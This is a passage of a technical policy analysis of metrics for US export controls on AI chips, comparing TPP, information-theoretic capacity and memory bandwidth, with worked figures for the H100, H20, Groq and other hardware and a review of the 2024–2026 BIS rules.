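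An older US metric, the processing data rate, avoided this problem by excluding copying. The government rated computers partly by this measure before 1991, and Gordon Bell considered it acceptable. In *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Lawrence (1989) described it as "essentially a bit processing rate", expressed in millions of bits per second. A processor with no instructions for addition or multiplication had a rate of zero. Hawkins and Vuduc's unit could similarly exclude copying, but someone would then have to list the operations that count, which their unit was meant to make unnecessary.

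*On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (Simon, 2011) classes a function as "true" computation only if its output has less entropy than its input, and as communication otherwise. This excludes the switch, but lost entropy would not work as a score either, because a circuit that always outputs zero loses the most. Hawkins and Vuduc's measure gives that circuit a score of zero, which Hawkins defended in a later forum discussion on the grounds that a fixed constant could replace such an operation. Useful computation usually keeps some of its input and discards the rest, and the number of bits kept does not show whether they were the right ones.

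### Where the channel begins and ends

The registers score so highly only if each one counts as a separate channel. If the boundary were around the whole chip, the score would include only data entering and leaving it. Hawkins and Vuduc do not specify where to draw this boundary, and for neural networks the choice can change the score more than a hundredfold.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of dot products, in which the hardware multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. Suppose each list has 256 8-bit numbers. If each multiplication counts as a channel, the inputs total 256 × 16 = 4,096 bits. If the whole dot product counts as one channel, the only output is the final sum, which lies between 0 and 256 × 255² = 16,646,400, so the capacity is at most about 24 bits. The second method therefore gives the same hardware a rating about 171 times lower for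 the same work at the same speed.

| Channel | Bits per 256-term dot product |
|---|---|
| 256 separate digital multiplications, by input width | 4,096 |
| The same multiplications, by distinct products | 3,610 |
| One digital dot product | 24 |
| One analog dot product with 64 readable levels | 6 |

An analog or optical multiplier produces no intermediate results to count. It looks nearly 700 times weaker than a digital chip if the metric counts every multiplication the digital chip performs, but only four times weaker if the metric counts only finished dot products for both.

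The other unusual devices have the same problem. In a Taalas chip the weights never change, so they are not inputs, and an 8-bit multiplication has 8 bits of input instead of 16. If the boundary is around the whole chip, the score falls almost to zero. A chip that generated 10,000 tokens per second from a vocabulary of 131,072 would output at most 170,000 bits per second. A spiking chip would at least score above zero. With a million neurons that each either fire or stay silent 1,000 times a second, it could reach a billion bits per second, equivalent to a TPP of 0.001. Groq's chip would score the same per multiplication as a GPU, and the metric would reflect the benefit of its on-chip memory only if memory were included as a stage.

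The processing data rate also had a boundary problem, because it depended on which processors the rules rated together. Lawrence compared two machines built from processors rated at 88 million bits per second each. Under an earlier version of the limits for China, a machine with 16 of these processors could qualify for a licence, while a machine with two could not. The 16 processors each had their own memory and were rated separately, but the two shared a memory, so the rules combined their ratings.

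*Using Information Theory to Study the Efficiency and Capacity of Computers* (Ryabko, 2010) counts information in instructions instead of data. It defines capacity as the logarithm of the number of different instruction sequences a computer can complete in a given time, divided by that time. For MMIX, a model computer used in teaching, this gives about 31.5 bits per clock cycle, close to the length of its 32-bit instructions. By this measure, an instruction that triggers thousands of multiplications would add no more to capacity than one of the same length and speed that adds two numbers. Hawkins and Vuduc regard a later version of this work as the closest to their own, but object that it ignores the data.

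### One unit or a model for each architecture

Hawkins and Vuduc restrict their formal treatment to deterministic, digital computing and leave extensions to future work. In the forum discussion, Hawkins went further and suggested that the measure could cover noisy, analog and neuromorphic (brain-like) hardware, and perhaps quantum computers. Hawkins argued that communication has had a universal measure for about 80 years, so computing could have one too.

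One answer is that a communication channel always serves the same purpose, to deliver a message unchanged, so an engineer can ignore what the message means. The value of a computation, however, depends on which function the hardware computes, and mutual information excludes that by design.

The opposing view is that no single architecture-neutral number is adequate, and that analysts should model each type of hardware separately, based on whatever limits its performance. For a GPU, this might be memory bandwidth or the gap between peak and achieved speed. For Groq's chips, it would be the number needed to hold an AI model and the links between them. For an analog chip, it would be noise and the circuits that convert its signals.

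Comparisons of existing hardware mostly support this view. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) finds that the wafer-sized processor in Cerebras's CS-3 has roughly 100 times the arithmetic throughput of contemporary Nvidia GPUs, but warns that comparing single accelerators is not like for like. For analog chips, the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) asks whether a noisy multiply-accumulate is equivalent to an exact digital one. It recommends penalising a chip that needs a larger model or retraining to recover its accuracy, which requires knowing what the chip will run.

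Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* that operation counts derived from optical hardware are not comparable with digital ones. A stack of optical masks may have many "layers" and millions of "neurons" and still perform only one linear transformation. They propose stating which numbers enter and leave the optical part, then finding a standard digital module that does equally well in its place. An official could in principle use the TPP of that digital module as the optical chip's rating. But the rating would depend on the task, and there is little data. None of the 16 recent optical systems that Ma and colleagues reviewed came with a test that replaced only the optical part.

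Researchers in physical computing have made more progress towards a general measure. *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems* (Ramachandran and Massar, 2026) measures how well a weighted sum of a device's readouts can reproduce each of a series of mathematical functions. Each function gets a score between 0 and 1, and the total score cannot exceed the number of readouts. Noise always lowers that limit. Ramachandran and Massar tested the method on laser pulses in an optical fibre, varying the laser's power and the fibre's length. The total score correlated strongly with performance on two small machine-learning tasks.

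Unlike the mutual-information score, this one shows which functions a device can compute. A device that copied its inputs would score only on linear functions, the simplest kind. But the total does not include speed, and the two small tasks are far simpler than running a language model.

Separate models probably describe hardware better than any general unit, but they are harder to write into law. BIS would have to define each category, makers would argue that their products belong in the most lenient one, and new designs would fall between categories. Even Adjusted Peak Performance, with only two categories, relied on rough weights.

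### Gaming and audit

If a rule used capacity without fixing the boundary, a manufacturer could describe each dot product as one operation. For the H100 at 8 bits, with 256-term dot products, this would cut the rating from 15,832 to about 93 without any change to the chip. BIS could prevent this by requiring everyone to count individual multiplications, but the resulting measure would be close to TPP again.

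Designers could also lower a chip's score by narrowing its output. The approximation takes the smaller of input and output width, so rounding every 8-bit product to 8 bits would halve the score. According to Hawkins and Vuduc, the 2022 export rule used the larger of the two widths, and BIS changed this to input width alone in 2023. Both versions of the rule are harder to exploit, since narrowing the output does not lower the rating.

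Auditing the approximate capacity of a digital chip is as easy as auditing TPP, because both need only bit widths and a peak rate. For an analog chip, an official would have to establish how many levels can be distinguished, which can vary with temperature, calibration and the time allowed for each reading. Measuring this requires a laboratory, and the manufacturer would have a reason to choose test conditions that lower the measured capacity.

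Hawkins considers mutual information at run time critical for measuring work, but it is even harder to audit. In Hawkins's example, a program that uses 64-bit arithmetic on data that would fit in 4 bits should not get 16 times the credit. Such a score depends on the software and the data, so an exporter cannot calculate it before a sale. Measuring it would also require detailed access to the chip. *The xPU-athalon* lists timings for individual computing routines as available on Nvidia, AMD and Google chips but not on chips from Groq, Cerebras, SambaNova or Intel's Gaudi line. An exporter could put capacity on a datasheet, as Hawkins suggests, but for digital chips that figure would give a licensing officer little information beyond TPP.

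## Memory bandwidth and capacity

Counting information corrected TPP's error on decode only after Hawkins and Vuduc included memory bandwidth. Exporters can already find bandwidth on a chip's datasheet, so a rule could use it directly. The datasheet also lists memory capacity. Bandwidth mostly determines how fast a chip can produce tokens, while capacity determines how many chips a model needs and how many users those chips can serve.

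### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how memory and arithmetic together limit a chip with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare types of hardware:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

A chip's speed on a task depends on its peak arithmetic rate P, its memory bandwidth B, and the task's arithmetic intensity I, which is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises steadily while memory bandwidth limits the chip, then goes flat at I = P/B, where the arithmetic rate becomes the limit.

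The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and fetch 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so a workload must perform about 590 operations per byte fetched to reach the chip's peak speed. The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations and fetch 4.0 terabytes per second, so a workload needs only 74 operations per byte to reach its peak.

Single-user decode performs two operations for each one-byte weight, so its intensity is only 2 operations per byte. In prefill, a 2,000-token prompt raises the intensity to about 4,000, and both chips reach their arithmetic limit.

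Serving several users at once raises the arithmetic intensity of decode, because each user adds two operations per byte of weights. If weights were the only memory traffic, arithmetic would become the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and 295 on the H100.

But the chip also has to read a separate key-value cache (KV cache) for each user. This cache holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, and the chip reads all of it to produce each new token. Users do not share these caches, so according to Patel and Singh this part of decode remains limited by memory however many users there are. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a modelling study from Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate an intensity of about 42 for Meta's Llama 3 405B with 32 users, compared with 64 if the chip read only the weights. They calculate about 90 for DeepSeek-V3,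 a Chinese model that compresses its KV cache.

| Work | Operations per byte | H100 (teraFLOPS) | H20 (teraFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Decode, Llama 3 405B, 32 users | 42 | 139 | 166 |
| Decode, DeepSeek-V3, 32 users | 90 | 301 | 296 |
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 4,000 | 1,979 | 296 |

The H20 is 20% faster than the H100 in the first two rows of the table, the two chips are equally fast in the third, and the H100 is 6.7 times faster in the last. Bandwidth correctly predicts the results in the first two rows, while TPP correctly predicts only the last.

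### How fast the H20 runs language models

The H100's bandwidth limits it to about 48 tokens per second for a single user of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights. The same calculation for the H20 gives

H20: 4.0 TB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20 is 19% faster than the H100, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its TPP. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated an advantage of over 20% before the H20 was in mass production, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts it at 20%. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, gives 20% more tokens per second at peak and a 25% shorter delay between tokens when there are few users.

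That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Somala doesn't name a test and all three figures may come from the SemiAnalysis estimate. Bandwidth also can't explain the full 25%, since 19% more bandwidth would shorten the delay by only 16%. If the 25% figure is right, software or the number of chips probably accounts for the rest.

Somala also reports that GPUs typically use about 10% of their peak arithmetic when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. At 8 bits, the H20 could supply a tenth of the H100's peak (198 teraFLOPS) but not half of it (990 teraFLOPS).

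### Capacity and the cost of splitting a model

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The difference seems small, but the weights have to fit first, and only the remainder is available for users. Patel and Singh give the size of one user's KV cache at 16 bits as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes

For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the key-value cache for one conversation takes up 1.3 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. With 70 gigabytes of 8-bit weights loaded, an H100 has room for seven of the shorter conversations and an H20 for 19. Under the roofline model, each user would get about 42 tokens per second on either chip, but the H20 would produce about 800 tokens per second in total, 2.7 times the H100's roughly 295. These are upper limits that ignore everything else a chip has to store.

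The H20's advantage disappears in a server with eight chips. The chips share one copy of the weights, so eight H100s have room for about 420 conversations and could produce about 17,800 tokens per second. Eight H20s have room for 520, but their arithmetic speed limits them to about 16,900 tokens per second. A licensing officer could therefore reach very different conclusions about the two chips depending on whether the comparison uses one of each or eight.

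Operators have to split ("shard") larger models across several chips, which must combine their partial results several times for every token. Davies and colleagues model the time per token as the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, plus the time spent on these exchanges. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger ones.

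Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a group of 128 chips spends 360 microseconds per token on exchanges between chips. That limits a single user to about 2,800 tokens per second, whatever the bandwidth. Going from 8 to 128 chips with 4 terabytes per second each multiplies total bandwidth by 16 but raises the modeled speed only from 486 to about 2,100 tokens per second.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes capacity more important relative to bandwidth. These models divide most of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token, but all the groups have to stay in memory. Mixtral 8×7B takes up 93 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but generating each token for a single user requires reading only about 26 gigabytes.

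A capacity threshold for individual chips would be easy to check but also easy to evade, because a buyer could use more chips that each fall below it. Capacity mainly sets the size of the smallest useful installation. Davies and colleagues calculate that serving Llama 3 405B to 32 users with 64,000 tokens of context each requires at least 881 gigabytes of memory, which takes 12 H100s or 10 H20s.

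### The 2024 control on memory density

The US government first controlled AI memory as a component. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies, the same kind of memory that serves as main memory in ordinary computers, stacked on top of each other and connected vertically. Memory makers sell the stacks separately, and a packaging company mounts them beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2:

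memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

BIS chose bandwidth density over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. All the HBM in production at the time exceeded the threshold. BIS wanted to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

The rule controls HBM starting at a bandwidth density of 2, and a licence exception allows some exports below 3.3. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives 3.3 as the control threshold. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists stack speeds for each HBM generation, which can be used to calculate how large a stack would have to be to reach each threshold.

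| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area at density 3.3 (mm²) | Area at density 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (2016) | 307 | 93 | 154 |
| HBM2E (2019) | 461 | 140 | 231 |
| HBM3 (2022) | 819 | 248 | 410 |
| HBM4 (2026) | 2,048 | 621 | 1,024 |

HBM stacks measure roughly 100 square millimetres, so HBM2 falls between the two thresholds and every newer generation exceeds both. This matches what officials told CSIS they intended.

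The exception depends on tracking as well as density. The chip's designer has to buy the memory directly, and the exporter has to ship it straight to the packaging site. If the site does not belong to a US or allied company, the finished chips have to come back to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks in them, a simpler check than most in the chip rules. If the count differs by more than 1% from the number shipped, the exporter has to resolve the discrepancy or report it to BIS within 60 days.

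Paragraph 3A090.c does not apply to memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that the controls on the finished chip would be sufficient for such packages. They were not sufficient for the H20, because its TPP and performance density were below the thresholds in both paragraphs that cover processors. Nvidia could therefore ship HBM3 to China inside the H20, even though no memory maker could ship it there separately.

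### The licence requirement of April 2025

The government closed this gap on 9 April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other circuit achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Fortune (2025), the controls also applied to AMD's MI308.

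This wording is hard to apply as a definition. If either property is enough, any chip with the H20's link speed of 900 gigabytes per second needs a licence, however slow its memory. The words "combination thereof" could mean that a chip has to match both figures, or that a surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in the other. Nvidia, which received the instruction, could presumably ask what the government meant, but a small exporter that had not received one would have had trouble even finding out that the test existed.

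Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but later reported $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). In late July, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). The requirement was therefore in full force too briefly to show how manufacturers would design around a bandwidth limit.

### For and against a bandwidth threshold

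IFP had argued for a memory-based control shortly before the government acted. In its view, the existing rules came from a time when developers made progress mainly through larger training runs. Since then, running models has become part of developing them. Developers use trained models to generate data for new ones, and reasoning models give better answers when they produce more tokens. Somala makes the same argument and adds that AI agents need to run continuously. If this is right, a rule that doesn't account for decode leaves out a growing share of what makes a chip valuable.

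IFP suggested two designs for a control. BIS could control any data-centre AI chip that shares a package with HBM already covered by 3A090.c, which would reuse an existing definition. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third parameter alongside TPP and performance density. The first is simpler, but it would treat a weak processor with one HBM stack the same as an H20. The second would let BIS set a bandwidth threshold and change it later.

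A bandwidth threshold should also become outdated more slowly than a TPP threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth and capacity of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit arithmetic performance has doubled every 1.4 years. At those rates, ordinary products would take more than twice as long to overtake the bandwidth threshold. This advantage may be shrinking, though, since an HBM4 stack has 2.5 times the bandwidth of an HBM3 stack from four years earlier.

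Bandwidth cannot replace TPP. A bandwidth limit set at the H20's 4.0 terabytes per second would exempt the H100, which has only 3.35 but is far better for training and prefill. The realistic proposal is therefore to use both measures, and most objections to bandwidth concern whether adding it would achieve much.

Buyers could get around a bandwidth limit on each chip by splitting the work across more chips, though they would pay more for packaging, power and networking. Two chips with 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth each can decode nearly as fast as one chip with 4. Under Davies and colleagues' assumptions for a small group of chips, the pair would spend 17.5 milliseconds per token reading a 70-gigabyte model from memory and 0.05 milliseconds on exchanges between the chips, a loss of 0.3%. Even if each exchange took 10 microseconds, the slowest they considered, the loss would be about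 14%. BIS anticipated similar splitting with memory stacks and used density to prevent it.

Model design can also shift the bottleneck between memory and arithmetic. Somala estimates that DeepSeek's compressed cache needs over 90% less memory than a standard one, which makes short and medium-length conversations depend more on arithmetic. Of the trends Ma and Patterson review, only diffusion models, which generate all their tokens at once and then refine them, increase the demand for arithmetic alone. If developers adopted diffusion models widely for text, TPP would become a better guide to inference and bandwidth a worse one. For now, though, the trend is mostly towards longer contexts and more reasoning, which both put more load on memory.

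### Which memory counts

The H100 and H20 keep their weights in HBM, so it is clear which bandwidth to measure. Groq's chip keeps them in on-chip memory called SRAM. Published figures for Groq differ because they describe different generations. The first chip has about 230 megabytes of SRAM and 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the version that Nvidia announced in 2026, after licensing Groq's technology, has about 500 megabytes and 150 terabytes per second. If a rule counted only HBM, or only DRAM, both Groq chips would score zero.

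TPP would not necessarily fill the gap. Davies and colleagues model a similar chip with 512 megabytes of memory and 117 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Its 1.13 petaFLOPS at 8 bits would give it a TPP of about 9,000, above the 4,800 threshold. But they find that with few users such a chip uses at most 1% of its arithmetic capacity. A designer could remove nine-tenths of the multipliers, reducing the TPP to about 900, and lose almost no decode speed for those users. The resulting chip would fall outside 3A090 but have 29 times the H20's bandwidth.

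Counting on-chip bandwidth at face value causes the opposite error, overstating how fast a chip can run a model. Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-2 has 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 22,000 terabytes per second. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, so that bandwidth would allow at most about 1.4 million tokens per second for one user. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured speed of 2,700, or 0.2% of that. The paper puts the wafer's bandwidth at 7,000 times a GPU's, but its system decoded only about 39 times faster than an Nvidia A100 running standard software. Part of the gap comes from passing results between hundreds of thousands of small cores. He and colleagues attribute the gap to current software, hardware and model designs, and expect it to narrow.

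Capacity is the other weakness of these chips. The weights of a 70-gigabyte model would fill about 300 first-generation Groq chips, and users' KV caches would need additional memory. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of Groq and Cerebras chips, and that both companies had to add external DRAM. A rule that counted all DRAM would then give these chips a score above zero, but the score would reflect the bandwidth of the slow external DRAM rather than that of the SRAM that makes the chips fast.

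A rule that counted all memory would include the caches and registers in every GPU, which feed the arithmetic units much faster than HBM does. BIS could exclude these small memories by setting a minimum size. To still cover the first Groq chip, which has only 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, the minimum would have to be below that figure but above the roughly 100 megabytes that He and colleagues give for a typical GPU. Such a minimum would probably not last, because GPU caches are growing.

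Computing inside memory makes the boundary even less clear. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, which puts small processors on the memory die itself, from processing near memory, which puts them on a separate die close by. With processing in memory, much of the traffic never leaves the die, so measuring bandwidth at the chip's pins understates it. In-memory processors can fall under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if their TPP and density are high enough, but an HBM stack with built-in processors might instead fall under 3A090.c as memory. These problems may not matter much for data centres yet. Ma and Patterson note that software has to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes for such chips, so a 70-gigabyte model needs over a thousand, and Davies and colleagues find the approach uncompetitive for serving many users.

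In an analog chip the weights never move, so they have no bandwidth to measure. An official could calculate an equivalent. If the chip applies 70 gigabytes' worth of weights 1,000 times per second, a digital chip would need 70 terabytes per second of bandwidth to match it. But this figure is a measure of output, and it assumes that the analog weights are as precise as the digital ones. The same applies to the weights wired into a Taalas chip. Both types still need ordinary memory for the KV cache, which changes with every token.

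| Device | HBM only (TB/s) | All DRAM (TB/s) | All memory (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 3.35 | higher, because of caches |
| H20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | higher, because of caches |
| Groq, first generation | 0 | 0 | about 80 |
| Analog or optical multiplier | KV cache at most | KV cache at most | no figure for the weights |
| Spiking chip with on-chip weights | 0 | 0 | depends on how one counts the memory beside each neuron |
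| Taalas | KV cache at most | KV cache at most | no figure for the weights |

Whether a rule covers only HBM or all DRAM makes no difference for these six devices, but it does for others. Many GPUs use GDDR, a cheaper DRAM made for graphics, and some designers want to stack DRAM directly on the processor. Davies and colleagues model such a chip with a memory bandwidth of 30 terabytes per second. In 3A090.c, BIS partly avoided the problem of defining memory by name by covering any DRAM above the density threshold, whether or not it follows the industry standard for HBM.

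Even a definition that counts "all DRAM" leaves out high-bandwidth flash, a proposed stack of the flash memory used in solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson list a 512-gigabyte stack with a read speed of 1,638 gigabytes per second, the same bandwidth as a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it is unsuitable for the KV cache. But weights do not change while a model is running, so a processor could read them from flash and keep only a little DRAM for the rest.

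### Gaming and verification

Removing a memory stack reduces both bandwidth and capacity, and it slows decode by about as much as it lowers the bandwidth rating, which makes bandwidth harder to game than many parameters. Lowering the memory's clock speed is more worrying because the stacks can still run faster. The H100's five HBM3 stacks would deliver 4.1 terabytes per second at the generation's top speed, and Nvidia already runs them about 18% below that speed. If a manufacturer sets the speed in software, the manufacturer or a determined customer might raise it after export. BIS could prevent this by rating each chip at the top speed of its installed stacks, though some products not designed to evade the controls would then get ratings they never reach.

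HBM is difficult to add later because the packaging company attaches it beside the processor with microscopic connections. Switching on a disabled stack would be easier. In the December 2024 rule, BIS clarified how it treats software keys that give access to hardware, but it did not change its existing policies on keys for dormant features, and these policies differ between product categories.

Sellers have already exploited the HBM rule's exception for processors. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung stacks to very simple processor chips so that buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this has stopped. The density formula may offer another way around the rule, because BIS uses the package's area when a stack has its own package. An HBM3 stack in a package 21 millimetres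 square would have a density of about 1.9 and, on a literal reading, fall outside 3A090.c. The buyer would still have to extract the stack undamaged.

Others bought early, which no choice of metric would have prevented. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung stacks in the month before the controls took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had acquired in the preceding months, while officials were hinting at the controls. Those 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight each.

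For chips with HBM, bandwidth is one of the easier properties to verify. Manufacturers advertise it, and an inspector can count the stacks in an opened or X-rayed package and look up their generation. Three companies make 97% of the world's HBM, so their sales records offer another check. The packaging company also knows what memory it is mounting, but a foundry that makes only the processor die may not. Bandwidth density is slightly harder to check because calculating it requires the stack area, which datasheets often omit. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* could not identify which stack areas BIS had used.

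An official with a working chip can also measure its memory bandwidth in minutes by timing how long it takes to copy a block of data much larger than the chip's caches. The result is a minimum, because the test cannot rule out a hidden faster setting. Writing the test for Groq's chip would require Groq's own software, and an analog chip would have nothing to copy.

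## Limits on several chip parameters at once

A memory bandwidth limit can cover the H20 but not the H100, while a TPP limit does the reverse. A rule covering both chips therefore needs at least two limits, and its drafters must decide how to combine them. Suppose BIS set one limit at 4,800 TPP and another at 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If a chip needed a licence only when it reached both, the H200 would need one, with 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H100 would not need one because its bandwidth is too low, nor would the H20 because its TPP is too low. If reaching either limit were enough, all three would need a licence.

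The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic rate and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid it with the A800 and H800 just by slowing their links. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that under this rule Nvidia's best chip had at most 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip it could export. The ratio was the same after the H200 decision of December 2025, probably because the H800 and the H200 have the same arithmetic rate.

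Drafters can also combine two parameters in one formula, so that a high value of one offsets a low value of the other. BIS did this in 2023 with performance density.

### Performance density and die area

Performance density divides TPP by die area, so a designer can lower it by adding silicon. For a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, the density limits amount to a minimum area:

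| TPP | Density must be below | Silicon needed to stay outside 3A090 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3.2 | more than 500 |
| 2,399 | 3.2 | about 750 |
| 2,400 | 1.6 | more than 1,500 |
| 4,799 | 1.6 | about 3,000 |

The required area doubles when TPP goes from 2,399 to 2,400, which explains why Nvidia stopped the H20 at 2,368.

A chip with the H20's TPP on a die of 600 square millimetres has a density of 3.95, so it needs a licence. If the designer enlarges the die to 800 square millimetres, the density drops to 2.96 and the chip falls outside 3A090. The manufacturer then gets about a quarter fewer chips from each wafer, and a larger share of them will have defects. But the designer could fill the extra area with on-chip memory, which would probably make the chip better at decode while lowering its density.

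This reverses the usual aim of chip design. *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), a doctoral thesis on how sanctions and supply shortages affect chips, points out that engineers normally try to get the most performance out of the least area. It calls the current rules counterintuitive from a designer's point of view.

The density limit still stops companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a quarter of an H100's TPP and area would have a TPP of 3,958 and the same density as the full chip, 19.4. It would be under the TPP limit of 4,800 but far over the density limit.

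The formula works much less well for optical chips. "Applicable die area" includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. BIS presumably excluded older silicon because it is cheap, and designers could otherwise add it to a package to lower the density. But manufacturers usually make optical circuits on older, planar processes, so an optical multiplier may have an applicable die area of zero. Its density would then be undefined, because the formula divides by that area. An exporter could argue that the chip therefore does not exceed the density limit, while an official could argue that it does because its density is infinite.

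Suppose BIS assigned such a chip a TPP of 2,000, and its maker then added a 50-square-millimetre digital control die made on a modern process. The density would be 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40, well within 3A090.a. If the 400 square millimetres of optics also counted, the density would be 4.4, which falls under the less strict 3A090.b. To avoid 3A090 entirely, the maker would need 625 square millimetres of modern silicon, over 12 times what the chip uses. The classification would depend almost entirely on the control die, which does little of the computing.

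### What designers can gain within the limits

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, studied how much performance a designer can recover while following the rules. The two Princeton computer architects identified the chip features that the rules limit: TPP, performance density and, in the 2022 version, link speed. They then searched through many possible designs that complied with those limits and compared their performance in running language models. This kind of search does not require building chips. *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a framework for evaluating hardware designs for running language models.

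The best compliant designs were 4% faster in prefill and 27% faster in decode than a baseline chip that the rules restrict. One would expect this difference from a rule based on arithmetic. The TPP limit caps prefill speed, so a designer can gain only a little there by keeping the arithmetic units busier. The limit leaves memory mostly unrestricted, and decode speed depends on memory.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach. Policymakers would choose the kind of hardware to restrict, identify the architectural features that make it good at its work, and limit those features alongside theoretical compute performance. They report that combined metrics gave distributions of predicted performance up to 42.4 times narrower than those from theoretical compute performance alone.

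As a simplified example, take a set of chips that all have the H20's TPP but whose memory bandwidth ranges from 0.5 to 4.0 terabytes per second. Each would produce between 7 and 57 tokens per second for a single user of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights. An official who knew only the TPP could not tell where in that range a chip belonged. If the official also knew that the bandwidth was between 3.8 and 4.0 terabytes per second, the range would shrink to between 54 and 57 tokens per second, which is 17.5 times narrower.

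The figure of 42.4 calls for some caution because, as the example also shows, it depends on how varied the designs are to begin with and how tightly the second parameter confines them. It is also the best result, not a typical one. Still, the finding that a second parameter helps agrees with the roofline model, and the opposite would be surprising.

The study covers only inference, so it cannot show how the same designs would perform in training. A design search also does not test whether a company could manufacture the best design at a reasonable price or write good software for it. A narrow spread among digital designs is not evidence of how the metric would rate an optical or spiking chip.

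The architecture-first approach could replace the current distinction between data-centre chips and others, which depends on how a company designs and markets a product. Ning and Wentzlaff argue that a rule could instead describe gaming chips whose architecture inherently limits their AI performance. Before BIS dropped the link-speed limit, Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS said that a rule based purely on computing power would be simpler than one that balanced it against link speed, but that it could catch the graphics chips in gaming computers.

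Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of 5,285. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which has 11% fewer cores and a TPP of 4,707, just below the 4,800 threshold for products not meant for data centres. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* cites tests in which the 4090D was about 10% slower in AI work and 5% slower in games. The two cards have the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia also left the 4090D's clock speed adjustable, so buyers could raise it until the card was as fast as the original. A limit on a feature that AI needs and games do not might have slowed AI work more and games less.

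### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026, BIS adopted a combination of TPP and memory bandwidth for deciding how to review licence applications, though not for classifying chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips that already need a licence for China or Macau. BIS normally presumes that it will deny these licences, but it now considers an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

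The regulation always joins the two limits with "and", so a chip qualifies only if it is below both. Reaching either limit restores the presumption of denial. This way of combining limits is stricter than the one in the 2022 test.

BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. AMD advertises the MI325X at about 1,307 teraFLOPS for dense 16-bit operations and 6.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Groq advertises up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its first chip, which has no DRAM.

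| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Total DRAM bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | yes |
| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 0 | yes |

The MI325X is 0.4% below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS probably chose that limit by looking at the MI325X, so it reflects which chips the government was willing to let companies sell more than any level of AI capability.

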